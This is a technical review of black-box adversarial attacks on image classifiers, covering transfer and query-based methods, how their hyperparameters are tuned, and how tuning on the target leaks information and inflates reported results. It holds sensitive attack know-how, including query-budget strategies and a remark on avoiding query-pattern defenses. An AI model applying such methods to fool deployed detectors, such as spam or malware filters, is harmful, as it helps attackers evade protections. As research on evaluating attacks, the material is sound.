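# Transfer-based and query-based black-box attacks on image classifiers, and how their hyperparameters may be tuned

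## The two kinds of attack and what each attacker is allowed to know

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that scores an image for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Small deliberate changes to the image can make that prediction wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) calls the altered image an adversarial example and notes that the change can be too subtle for a person to notice. One of its scenarios is a spammer who alters an image file so that a social network's spam detector lets it through.

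The spammer would not normally have the detector's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. An attack made without them is a black-box attack, of which there are two kinds. A query-based attack sends images to the classifier under attack, the target model, and uses its answers to improve the images. A transfer-based attack crafts its images on a different network, the surrogate model, which the attacker holds in full, and gets no answers from the target while doing so. Both kinds have hyperparameters, settings that must be fixed before the attack runs, such as the size of each step and the number of steps. A transfer attacker cannot choose these in the obvious way, by trying several settings and keeping the one that fools the target most often, because that requires answers from the target, which the attacker is assumed never to get.

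### Budgets and success rates

The attack may change the image only slightly, and the perturbation budget ε sets the limit. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attack must keep ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Most work on transfer uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values running from 0 to 255, a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats 16/255 as common practice. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses 8/255, and *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) uses 4/255 by default. A larger budget makes an attack easier, so success rates measured under different budgets are not comparable.

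An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model returns any wrong class. Its success rate over n adversarial examples is

(1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ],

where f is the target model, yᵢ the true class of image i, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A targeted attack must produce one particular class chosen in advance, so the condition becomes f(xᵢ′) = cᵢ, with cᵢ the chosen class. That is a good deal harder to transfer. The choice of starting images matters too, since a classifier that already gets the clean image wrong hands the attack a free success. Li and colleagues therefore drew 5,000 images that all their target models classify correctly from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that most of this research uses.

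### What the attacker can see

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In the white-box case, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects its output. Black-box threat models differ mainly in what the target returns to the attacker. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by such assumptions, separating attacks that can query the target before sending the final adversarial input from those that cannot.

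A target that accepts queries may return scores for all classes, scores for only the top few, or just the predicted label. Scores let an attacker estimate from small trial changes which way to adjust the pixels. With scores for all classes, several published attacks find many untargeted adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries each. Label-only attacks have less information but can still do better in practice. When Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based method to a target that reveals only its top score, an existing label-only attack mostly outperformed it. Attackers also differ in their query budget, the number of images they may send. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion can keep this budget small, but someone who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware can query it as often as they like.

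Other attackers get no answers from the target model. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that must evade a victim's detection system its maker cannot access. This is the setting of transfer attacks, and in *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) allow no queries to the target during crafting.

A transfer attacker who never queries the target may still know something about it. The attacker in Li and colleagues' work doesn't know the target's architecture, weights or image pre-processing, but does have its training data, or at least a surrogate that someone trained on the same data. Gubri and colleagues make the same assumption. This assumption is generous, since companies often keep their training data private, and it matters when a paper describes its attacker as knowing nothing.

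### The basic transfer attack

The standard method is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM for short, also known as the basic iterative method. Write s for the surrogate, y for the true class, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's prediction gets worse. The attack starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats one update T times:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(s(xₜ), y) ) }

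The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by α, the step size. Clip then limits each value to within ε of the original and keeps the image valid. After T rounds, the attacker sends the final image to the target. For a targeted attack, the update replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class.

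The target model f does not appear in the update. The hyperparameters are α, T and any that a refinement adds, such as a momentum factor μ that sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. The budget ε, by contrast, belongs to the threat model, and raising it changes the problem. Choices of α and T vary quite a bit. Wang and colleagues run 10 steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones, Li and colleagues run 100 steps of 1/255, and Gubri and colleagues run 50 steps of one tenth of the budget.

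The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues illustrates the problem with choosing the settings that work best on the surrogate, which the attacker can test freely. They crafted untargeted examples on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and measured success rates on that network and on others, including the vision transformers ViT and Swin.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
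|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of size ε | 49.2 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps of size ε/10 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

Increasing the number of steps from one to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other model in the table. Adding momentum barely changes success on the surrogate, where there is no room left to improve, but more than doubles it on Inception-v3. A researcher who measured success only on the surrogate would learn little about which attack to use and could be misled, so it is tempting to measure success on the target too.

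The attacker must choose the surrogate's architecture, how long to train it, with which optimiser and on what kind of data. These choices are hyperparameters too, because they can affect how strong the attack is. Awad and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice, adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples to harden it. They crafted examples on four small architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and recorded how often larger target models still classified the examples correctly (so lower means a stronger attack). Switching to adversarially trained surrogates cut average accuracy from 32.9% to 26.6% against ordinary targets. Against adversarially trained targets, it cut accuracy from 48.1% to 13.2%, a drop more than five times as large.

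### Why examples transfer at all

If two networks compute exactly the same function, any input that fools one also fools the other, even if their internal workings differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes this point formally. Networks trained on similar data for the same task compute similar functions, so some inputs that fool one also fool another. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few per cent to almost all.

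Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, traced the variation to three quantities, and a little algebra shows where two of them come from. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by roughly δ · g, where g is the target's gradient at the image. The attacker does not know g, so pushes along the surrogate's gradient instead. If the budget limits the ordinary Euclidean length of δ to ε, the rise comes to

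ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

with θ the angle between the two gradients. A target with large gradients is easier to fool, and a surrogate whose gradients point the same way as the target's is better at fooling it. The remaining quantity is how erratic the surrogate's loss is. On a rugged loss surface the attack tends to settle on a peak peculiar to the surrogate.

The angle θ is a property of a pair of models, and recent work confirms that the pairing matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on how the source and target were related, with a shared network backbone mattering more for one attack and shared pretraining and training data mattering more for another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers have such similar sensitivities that a plain iterative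 attack transfers among them about as well as one designed for transfer. If success depends on the pair, the best settings may too, so settings tuned on a particular target can reflect that target as well as what makes an attack good in general.

### Twenty settings, 20,000 answers

Suppose a researcher tests 20 combinations of step size and momentum for a transfer attack. For each combination, the researcher draws 1,000 images, crafts adversarial examples on the surrogate, and measures the share that the target misclassifies. The best combination reaches 43%. The researcher then reports a transfer attack with a 43% success rate and no queries to the target, even though choosing the hyperparameters took 20,000 queries.

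But 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 images went through the target before the attack was chosen. An attacker making the same choice would have to send those images and read the answers, which counts as query access with label-only feedback under Suya and colleagues' distinction. At 100 queries per image, 20,000 queries would be enough to run a score-based attack on 200 images.

Gubri and colleagues write that, in their own experiments, choosing a setting by its success on the reported targets would be data leakage that "violates our no-query threat model", and they liken it to a query-based attack. The rest of this report uses "target leakage" for cases where information about the reported target models influences the choice of an attack's settings.

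Researchers in domain generalization had already met this problem. They try to train classifiers that work on kinds of data absent from training, such as sketches after training on photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call a result an "oracle" result if its settings were chosen on the test domain. They allow at most 20 queries per algorithm for such results and do not accept them as valid benchmarking. They count one query per setting, because the researcher sees one accuracy figure for each. An attacker facing a deployed classifier gets an answer for each image, so 20,000 queries is the fairer count here.

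The researcher has two decent replies. The first is that tuning leaks very little information about the target. Picking one option out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, whereas a query attack adapts every image separately. That is true, and it limits how closely the attack can fit the target, but 4.3 bits can still be the difference between a poor setting and a good one. In the table above, a choice among three attacks moves success on Inception-v3 between 17.7% and 37.4%. The second reply is that anyone can use a setting once it is published, so a later attacker need not send a single query. This is also true, and it is why tuned settings are worth publishing, but it does not make the published 43% a reliable estimate for the later attacker, who faces a different target on which nobody tuned anything.

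### A breach and a bias

Two different things have gone wrong in the example, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is that choosing a setting by its results on the target breaches the threat model, because the attacker the paper describes could not have made that choice. More data does not help. Even if the researcher tested a million images per setting and knew precisely which setting worked best on this target, that knowledge would still have come from using the target.

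The other is a statistical bias called selection optimism, the amount by which the best of many measured scores tends to exceed what the same setting achieves on new targets. Part of it is luck with the images. If all 20 combinations had a true success rate of 40%, each measured rate would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 would average close to 43%. (Using the same 1,000 images for every setting shrinks this excess, because the scores then rise and fall together.) The rest is luck with the target, because a setting may happen to suit this network better than it suits most others.

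Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, noticed that a momentum attack transferred best at some intermediate step and got worse afterwards, so comparisons between attacks depend on where each one stops. They therefore ran 100 steps and chose the stopping point by leave-one-out validation, scoring each image at the step where the target misclassified the largest share of the other images. Because no image helps to choose its own stopping point, this largely removes the effect of luck with the images. However, the same target is used to choose the stopping points and to score the attack, and the procedure requires the target's output for every image at each of the 100 steps. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks, each at its best, and the stated purpose was fairness between methods. It does not give the success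 rate of an attacker without queries, who would have to guess when to stop.

Unlike a transfer attacker, a query-based attacker may query the target, so it may also tune on the target if the tuning queries count towards the query budget. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) does something similar with surrogates. It found that a transfer attack from a randomly picked surrogate can do far worse than a black-box attack, so it openly uses a few preliminary queries on the target to pick the best surrogate. Counting the tuning queries does not remove the selection bias, however. A query attack that reports the best of 20 scores on the images used to select it overstates its success, just as a transfer attack would, so it needs fresh images for the final measurement.

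Researchers in other fields have measured versions of the combined effect. In few-shot learning, a language model is meant to learn a task from a handful of examples, but researchers had been using many more to choose prompts and settings. When *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) restricted the choice of hyperparameters to the few examples allowed, the performance of one leading method dropped by 2 to 10% across eight tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measured leakage as the gap between oracle selection and ordinary validation. The gap narrowed as the number of test domains grew, since one choice of settings then had to suit all of them. By analogy, choosing one setting for ten targets together should leak less than choosing a separate setting for each, but the numbers do not carry over to attacks on classifiers because the problems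 are different.

### What a researcher can hold out

In ordinary machine learning, holding out data means setting aside some examples for the final test. A transfer attack has three things to hold out.

The target models matter most. A researcher can choose settings on one group of models, the validation targets, and report success only on another, the test targets. This stays within the threat model because an attacker could also tune settings on models downloaded from the internet. It also avoids inflating the reported score by tuning settings on the same models used to measure success. How well that score predicts success on a real target still depends on how much the test targets resemble it.

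Using fresh images for the final measurement keeps a chance fit to the tuning images from inflating the result. As the leave-one-out case shows, it does not restrict the attacker's access to the target model.

Surrogate training runs are the easiest to forget. Two networks with the same architecture and training recipe differ because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and attacks made on one of them may transfer unusually well. If a researcher compares ten recipes using one trained network each, the best result may be due to chance. Training new surrogates with the chosen recipe and reporting their results corrects for this. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images on which training takes little compute, Gubri and colleagues train each surrogate three times because a real attacker would have to train their own surrogate and use whatever that run produced.

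## A query attack that pays for its own tuning

A query-based attacker has access to the target and may tune the attack on it, as long as the tuning queries count towards the budget. Tuning is worthwhile only if the better setting later saves more queries than the search used. The numbers in a two-page experiment from 2018 are enough to estimate when that happens.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

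A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient. An attacker who sees the target's scores can instead estimate the target's own gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the loss changes. Let ℓ(x) be the loss the attacker computes from the scores returned for image x. Probing one pixel value at a time is impractically slow. Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, gives the number of queries as 2d for an image with d values. A colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

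The cheaper way is to move all the pixels at once in a random direction u, and to repeat this for n directions. The one-sided estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [ (ℓ(x + δuᵢ) − ℓ(x)) / δ ] · uᵢ

and the two-sided estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [ (ℓ(x + δuᵢ) − ℓ(x − δuᵢ)) / 2δ ] · uᵢ

The probe size δ sets how far each test image lies from x. Each fraction approximates the slope of the loss along uᵢ. A direction that raises the loss steeply therefore gets a large weight in the average, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The attacker then takes an ordinary gradient step with ĝ, clips the result to the perturbation budget and repeats the process.

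For n directions, the one-sided estimate takes n + 1 queries, since every fraction shares the same ℓ(x), while the two-sided estimate takes 2n. The extra queries buy accuracy. Along a direction u, the loss is approximately

ℓ(x + δu) ≈ ℓ(x) + aδ + bδ² + cδ³,

where a is the slope the attacker wants and b comes from the curvature of the loss. The one-sided fraction works out as a + bδ + cδ². In the two-sided fraction the curvature term is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves a + cδ². A large δ therefore does more damage to the one-sided estimate. A tiny δ carries a different risk, because the two losses then differ so little that rounding in the returned scores can swamp the difference. The best δ depends on the shape of the target's loss, which the attacker cannot see in advance.

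Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that score-based attacks still widely use the one-sided estimate, so the choice of δ still matters.

### Hayes's experiment

Hayes ran an iterative gradient attack with estimated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition, under an L∞ perturbation budget of ε = 0.05 (about 13/255). The target for each image was the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and the attack succeeded if the model predicted that class within one million queries. Hayes compared three ways of drawing the random directions: NES draws each entry of the direction u from a normal distribution, RDSA draws it uniformly between −1 and 1, and SPSA sets it to +1 or −1 at random. The table gives the success rate and the median number of queries.

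| Estimate | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, two-sided | 100%; 14,815 | 100%; 17,723 | 100%; 20,222 |
| RDSA, two-sided | 100%; 13,719 | 100%; 18,564 | 100%; 19,635 |
| SPSA, two-sided | 100%; 14,586 | 100%; 17,442 | 100%; 19,916 |
| SPSA, one-sided | 9.88%; 50,206 | 91.59%; 23,816 | 99.89%; 10,244 |

Every two-sided attack succeeded on every image, and how it drew directions hardly mattered. A poor δ only added some thousands of queries per image. The one-sided attack, however, depended on δ to work at all. At δ = 0.01 it failed on nine images in ten, while at δ = 0.0001 it almost always succeeded and had the lowest median in the table, 3,475 queries below that of the best two-sided attack. Two-sided SPSA at the same δ needed nearly twice as many queries, which is about what one would expect, since a two-sided estimate takes 2n queries and a one-sided estimate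 takes n + 1.

The one-sided and two-sided attacks also work best at opposite ends of the range of δ. All three two-sided attacks were fastest at δ = 0.01, but the one-sided attack nearly always failed there, so an attacker who reused a two-sided attack's δ for the one-sided attack would have picked the worst of the three values.

### What it costs to find the good δ

An attacker who wants to use the low-query one-sided attack but doesn't know δ could try all three values on ten images, with Hayes's cap of one million queries per attempt. We can estimate the total queries by counting the median number of queries for each success and one million for each failure.

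- At δ = 0.01, one success and nine failures cost about 9.05 million queries.
- At δ = 0.001, nine successes and one failure cost about 1.21 million.
- At δ = 0.0001, ten successes cost about 0.10 million.

The search uses roughly 10.4 million queries, nearly all of them on attempts that fail. Tuning saves 3,475 queries per image, so the attacker has to attack about 3,000 more images to save as many queries as the search used.

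Nobody sensible would let a failing attempt run for a million queries, however. If the attacker abandons each attempt after 20,000, the whole search costs at most 600,000 queries and pays off after about 170 images. The good δ would still stand out, because more than half of its attempts finish within that limit and fewer than half do at either of the other values. It is cheaper still to run the three values side by side on each image and stop when one of them succeeds. That costs about 3 × 10,244 queries per image, or some 307,000 for ten images, and pays off after about 90 more. (The ten images have then been attacked too, and crediting them lowers the figure to about 50.)

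In general, a search that costs C queries is worth making when

m · s > C,

where m is the number of images still to attack and s the saving on each. In this example C varies more than thirtyfold with how soon the attacker gives up on a bad setting.

These figures are rough because they rest on medians. The total number of queries depends on the mean, which a few hard images can pull far above the median, and the difference between two medians is not the saving on a typical image. The median of 50,206 at δ = 0.01 can only describe the tenth of the images on which the attack succeeded, presumably the easiest ones. The saving also depends on which attack would otherwise have been used. The figure of 3,475 assumes the best two-sided attack, which also takes some knowledge to run. Against two-sided NES at δ = 0.0001, the saving is 9,978 queries per image, which offsets the 10.4-million-query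 search after about 1,000 images.

Ten images are usually enough to distinguish δ = 0.001 from δ = 0.0001 if the attacker compares query counts, which have medians of about 24,000 and 10,000. Success rates alone would often fail to separate the two settings, because at a true success rate of 91.59%, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is about 42%.

### Counting the search, or avoiding it

The tuned one-sided attack's figure of 10,244 queries per image is fair only if δ is known without a search. Spreading the search's C queries over m images raises the figure to 10,244 + C/m. For 100 images, the search with a 20,000-query limit brings it to about 16,200, which is worse than the best two-sided attack. The side-by-side search brings it to about 13,300, which is slightly better than the best two-sided attack.

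An attack that works at almost any setting can therefore be worth extra queries. An attacker with only one image to alter can't spread the search for a good setting over later images. Picking one of Hayes's three values of δ at random gives the one-sided attack an average success rate of 67%, whereas the two-sided attack succeeds with any of them. The two-sided attack uses between 3,475 and 9,978 more queries than a perfectly tuned one-sided attack, but for one image, or a few dozen, those queries seem worth using to avoid the risk of a bad δ.

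Another approach is to design an attack with fewer settings. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) argued that gradient-estimation attacks depend too heavily on learning rates, decay rates and update rules. Their attack uses none of these. It sets every pixel value to either the original plus ε or the original minus ε, and searches for the best assignment in blocks, switching a block between the two when that raises the loss. It then splits the blocks into quarters and continues. The starting block size is still a setting, and Moon and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 pixels. Success rates and query counts varied less across those sizes than they did for Bandits, a gradient-estimation attack, when its probe size and other settings changed.

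### Random search and label-only attacks

Random search also works without a gradient. The attacker proposes a random change to the image, queries the target, and keeps the change only if it improves the loss. The best-known example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), in which each proposal is a randomly placed square patch that shifts every colour channel by plus or minus ε from the original. The setting p is the share of the image's pixels that the first squares cover, so p = 0.05 means a square about 50 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. The attack then shrinks the squares by halving p at eight fixed points in the query budget. Random search has no δ to tune, but a bad square size also wastes queries, because squares that are too big stop improving the loss and squares that are too small improve it slowly.

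A label-only attacker cannot use either formula above, because a small probe nearly always leaves the predicted label unchanged, which makes the difference zero. The usual remedy is to start from an image that the target already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original while it stays wrong (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023, *BlackboxBench*). Early attacks did this by a random walk along the boundary between classes, while later ones search over directions. Sign-OPT finds the distance from the original to the boundary by binary search, then tests whether turning the direction slightly would shorten that distance, typically with 200 random turns per estimate (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). The size of the turn is a small constant much like δ. RayS, also label-only, has no such constant. It considers only directions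 that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, flips the sign of one block at a time, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary nearer.

### Where published attacks get their settings

Andriushchenko and colleagues treat p as Square Attack's only free parameter. They swept it on ResNet-50, one of the three ImageNet models on which they report results, and used the best value for all three. The per-image query counts leave out the sweep. For ResNet-50, they therefore understate the queries used, but for the other two models p came from a different network, as it would for an attacker who tuned it on their own model. The paper calls even an approximate grid search over p "prohibitively expensive" for an attacker, which is a good reason to publish a default value and also a reason to count the queries used to find it.

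The schedule that shrinks the squares is also a setting that can affect the attack's strength. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) compares the original schedule with the one in AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness, by measuring the share of images that the target still classifies correctly. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, that share after 500 queries was 59.8% under the original schedule and 54.6% under AutoAttack's, but the gap had almost closed by 5,000 queries. On one CIFAR-10 model, the original schedule was stronger, by 2.8 points at 5,000 queries. Two groups of experienced researchers had designed these schedules by hand, and neither schedule was best in every test.

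Benchmark designers face the same choice for dozens of attacks. Zheng and colleagues implemented 29 query-based attacks and gave each one fixed settings across datasets and goals. They set p to 0.05 throughout for Square Attack, whereas its inventors had suggested 0.3 as a default on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for targeted attacks on ImageNet. Fixed settings need no tuning queries on the targets, but they may understate an attack's effectiveness in conditions they weren't chosen for.

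A more recent score-based method shows why tuning matters less when an attack is insensitive to its hyperparameter. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) starts with an untargeted attack and, after a short prefix, switches to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class is then leading. With a 10,000-iteration budget, this raised the success rate of SimBA, a simple random-search attack, on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. The new hyperparameter is when to switch, and values from 5 to 500 iterations gave results with no statistically significant difference. Tariolle and Yger ran these checks on ResNet-50, which is also the reported target with the largest gains. Tuning on a reported target can inflate the results, but because a hundredfold range of values gave about the same result, the choice of value cannot have raised the score by much. With 100 images, the test could still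 have missed a difference of a few points.

Other choices mattered far more than the timing. When Tariolle and Yger aimed SimBA at a random wrong class, its success fell to 14%. Square Attack's default margin loss compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class. Replacing it with a cross-entropy loss cut the attack's success on ResNet-50 from 98.7% to 85.0%. With the margin loss, the new method gave no improvement. The budgets count iterations, and SimBA averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, so 10,000 iterations can mean nearly 15,000 queries.

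Researchers have become stricter about counting the queries that label-only attacks use to get started. A targeted label-only attack must find a direction that reaches the chosen class before it can improve anything. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this by randomly altering an example image of the chosen class and testing each resulting direction with one query, and they count every test toward the query budget. With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 81.0% of images, against 69.5% for the best of five rivals. They also compared design choices, such as the number of example images, on the same target models that supply the headline results. The budget covers only the queries within each attack, so it excludes the queries used to choose between designs. The Square Attack sweep followed the same convention.

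Liu and colleagues build their starting direction from the frequency content of the clean image, on the theory that classifiers are more sensitive in some frequency bands than in others. The attacker can do this part of the preparation on their own computer, without querying the target.

### Learning the settings on another model

Yatsura and colleagues' learned version of Square Attack replaces the hand-made rules with two small neural networks, called controllers. One sets the size of the next square and the other sets the probability of each colour, based on how much of the query budget has been used and how often recent proposals succeeded. If large squares keep working on a particular image, the controller uses them for longer. This adjustment needs no extra queries because it relies on the results of the queries that carry out the attack.

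The controllers still need training. Yatsura and colleagues trained them on a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, chosen because an attacker could train such a model with little compute. They used 1,000 images, kept apart from those in the final evaluation, with 1,000 queries per image and ten passes through the set. The total is about ten million model evaluations, close to the number in the wasteful search for δ worked out above, but all of them ran on a model the attacker owns, so training required no queries to the targets.

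They then compared the attack with the better of the two hand-made schedules on each of 16 other CIFAR-10 models. At 500 queries, the attack left a smaller share of images correctly classified than that schedule did, by 4.3 percentage points on average and at least 3.1 on every model. The average advantage fell to 1.6 points at 2,500 queries and 0.4 at 5,000, where the attack did slightly worse on one model. So the learned settings helped most when queries were scarce, which is when an attacker has the fewest to spare for tuning on the target.

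All 16 models, like the one used for training, were built to resist attack, which may have made the transfer easier. But the same controllers also worked on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which take larger images and have a hundred times as many classes. In targeted attacks on a standard ResNet-50 with 2,500 queries, the share of images on which the attack failed fell from 62.5% with the original schedule to 27.8% with the controllers. The only exception was in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, where the original schedule did better by 0.3 points at both 2,500 and 5,000 queries.

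Offline training also leaves less for a defender to notice. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could refuse to answer a series of inputs that differ only slightly, which would stop most score-based attacks. Trying three values of δ on the same ten images on that system produces many such series before the real attack begins.

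## An attack that combines surrogates with a few queries

Some attacks craft candidate images on surrogates, then use the target's outputs to choose among them. The most efficient of these hybrids need only a few queries per image, so tuning one on the target can easily take more queries than the attack itself. Cai, Song and colleagues introduced one such hybrid, BASES, in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022). It often succeeds with its first image.

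### Twenty surrogates and twenty weights

BASES has an inner loop that runs on the attacker's computer and an outer loop that queries the target. The inner loop is a transfer attack on several surrogates at once. Each surrogate i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. For a targeted attack, the inner loop looks for an image x′ within the perturbation budget that minimises

Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(x′, c),

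where c is the chosen class and Lᵢ is surrogate i's margin loss, meaning its highest score for any other class minus its score for c. Ten gradient steps produce the image. Different weights produce different images, because a surrogate with more weight has more influence on each step.

The outer loop starts with equal weights (0.05 each for 20 surrogates) and sends the resulting image to the target. If that image fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and crafts two new images, one with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by the same amount, rescaling so the weights still sum to 1. The attacker queries the target with both images, keeps the weights that gave the lower loss, and moves on to the next surrogate. Each adjustment takes two queries. Cai and colleagues stop after 50 queries, which allows 24 adjustments, or slightly more than one pass through the surrogates.

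The attack needs few queries because it has few weights to search. Probing 20 weights in both directions takes 40 queries, whereas probing every pixel value in the same way would take more than half a million. Cai and colleagues also tried replacing this trial and error with the exact gradient of the target's loss, which a black-box attacker cannot compute, and the two methods worked about equally well.

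### What the target's answers add

Cai and colleagues reported attacks on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, trying to make the classifier predict a class assigned to each image. They compared BASES with two earlier hybrids, TREMBA and GFCS, which they allowed 500 queries per image. The table gives the targeted success rate and the mean number of queries.

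| Target | BASES | TREMBA | GFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9%; 3.0 | 89.2%; 92 | 89.1%; 101 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4%; 1.8 | 90.5%; 70 | 95.2%; 76 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7%; 1.8 | 85.1%; 100 | 92.9%; 86 |

These means must leave out the images on which the attack failed. On VGG-19, it failed on 4.1% of images after about 50 queries each. Including those images would push the standard deviation above 9, but the published figure is 5.4. Counting the failures raises the BASES mean on VGG-19 from 3.0 queries to about 4.9. The same correction gives means of about 136 for TREMBA and 145 for GFCS, so BASES still needs nearly 30 times fewer queries than either.

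GFCS and BASES had the same 20 surrogates, so their comparison is fair, but TREMBA used only four. When BASES also had four, it did better than TREMBA at low query counts, but TREMBA could reach a higher success rate with more queries. In their own benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also found that score-based attacks with surrogates, including BASES, use both queries and perturbation efficiently.

Much of the attack's success comes from transfer alone. The first image, crafted with equal weights on the surrogates, fooled DenseNet-121 in 75.5% of cases. When Cai and colleagues ran Square Attack, a random search over square patches, on the failed images for up to 500 further queries, about a third of them succeeded. Adjusting the surrogate weights instead worked for nearly all of them within 50 queries, so the target's answers were far more useful for weighting surrogates than for choosing patches.

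### Where the settings came from

In the supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai and colleagues write that they chose the settings that "achieve the best performance for our experiments". To choose them, they ran trials on VGG-19, one of the three reported targets, using the first 100 of the 1,000 reported images. They compared two loss functions, three ways of combining the surrogates, five step sizes for the inner loop, five orders in which to adjust the surrogates and five sizes of weight change, which gave 20 curves of success against number of queries. They also compared sets of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates on all three targets, using 100 images. The published mean query counts do not include the queries used in any of these trials.

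Most of the settings mattered little. The two losses performed similarly, the order made no difference, and the attack worked with a wide range of weight changes. Step size mattered more, and Cai and colleagues picked the best of the five, which was three times the usual ε/10. Success also rose with each increase in the number of surrogates. The team chose the surrogates for variety and did not test other sets of 20, but their set includes models closely related to every target, such as VGG-13 for VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 for DenseNet-121.

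This tuning probably did little to inflate the success rates. The trials on VGG-19 used only a tenth of the reported images, and the attack succeeds less often on VGG-19 than on the other two targets, although VGG-19 may just be the hardest to fool. A choice among five step sizes could not plausibly explain a thirtyfold advantage over rivals, especially as Cai and colleagues also tuned the step size of GFCS. The tuning matters much more for the claim that an attack needs about three queries per image.

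### A sweep larger than the attack

Suppose an attacker repeats the 20 trials on a target and each uses 4.9 queries per image, the corrected VGG-19 figure. The sweep costs

20 × 100 × 4.9 = 9,800 queries.

Attacking all 1,000 reported images takes 4,900 queries, half as many. Some of the 20 curves probably repeat the same default setting, and the attacker could skip the trials of surrogate order. That leaves 12 distinct settings and about 5,900 queries, still more than the reported attack. The true total would probably be higher, because poor settings fail more often and each failure uses up to 50 queries.

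For an attacker with 100 images, the full sweep's 9,800 queries raise the average from 4.9 queries per image to about 103. In Hayes's experiment, even the tuned attack took about 10,000 queries per image, so 9,800 more would hardly change the total for a large batch.

An attack that needs fewer queries per image also needs fewer per tuning trial. The same 20 trials with GFCS would take about 290,000 queries. But Cai and colleagues justify their low query limit by saying that legitimate users of many real services cannot make many queries, and an attacker under such a limit may not have enough for even a small sweep. Suppose the service allows 500 queries in all, enough to attack about 100 images. Trying five step sizes on ten images each would use about 245, nearly half the allowance. Using fewer queries per image does not reduce the number of images needed to tell two settings apart, and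 ten images give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. If the attack succeeds on half of them, the standard error is 16 percentage points.

Because the step size already affects the first image, the attacker can tune it with fewer queries by sending only that image for each setting and skipping the weight adjustments. Testing five step sizes on 100 images then takes 500 queries, with a standard error of about 5 points. That is a big improvement, but it uses the entire allowance.

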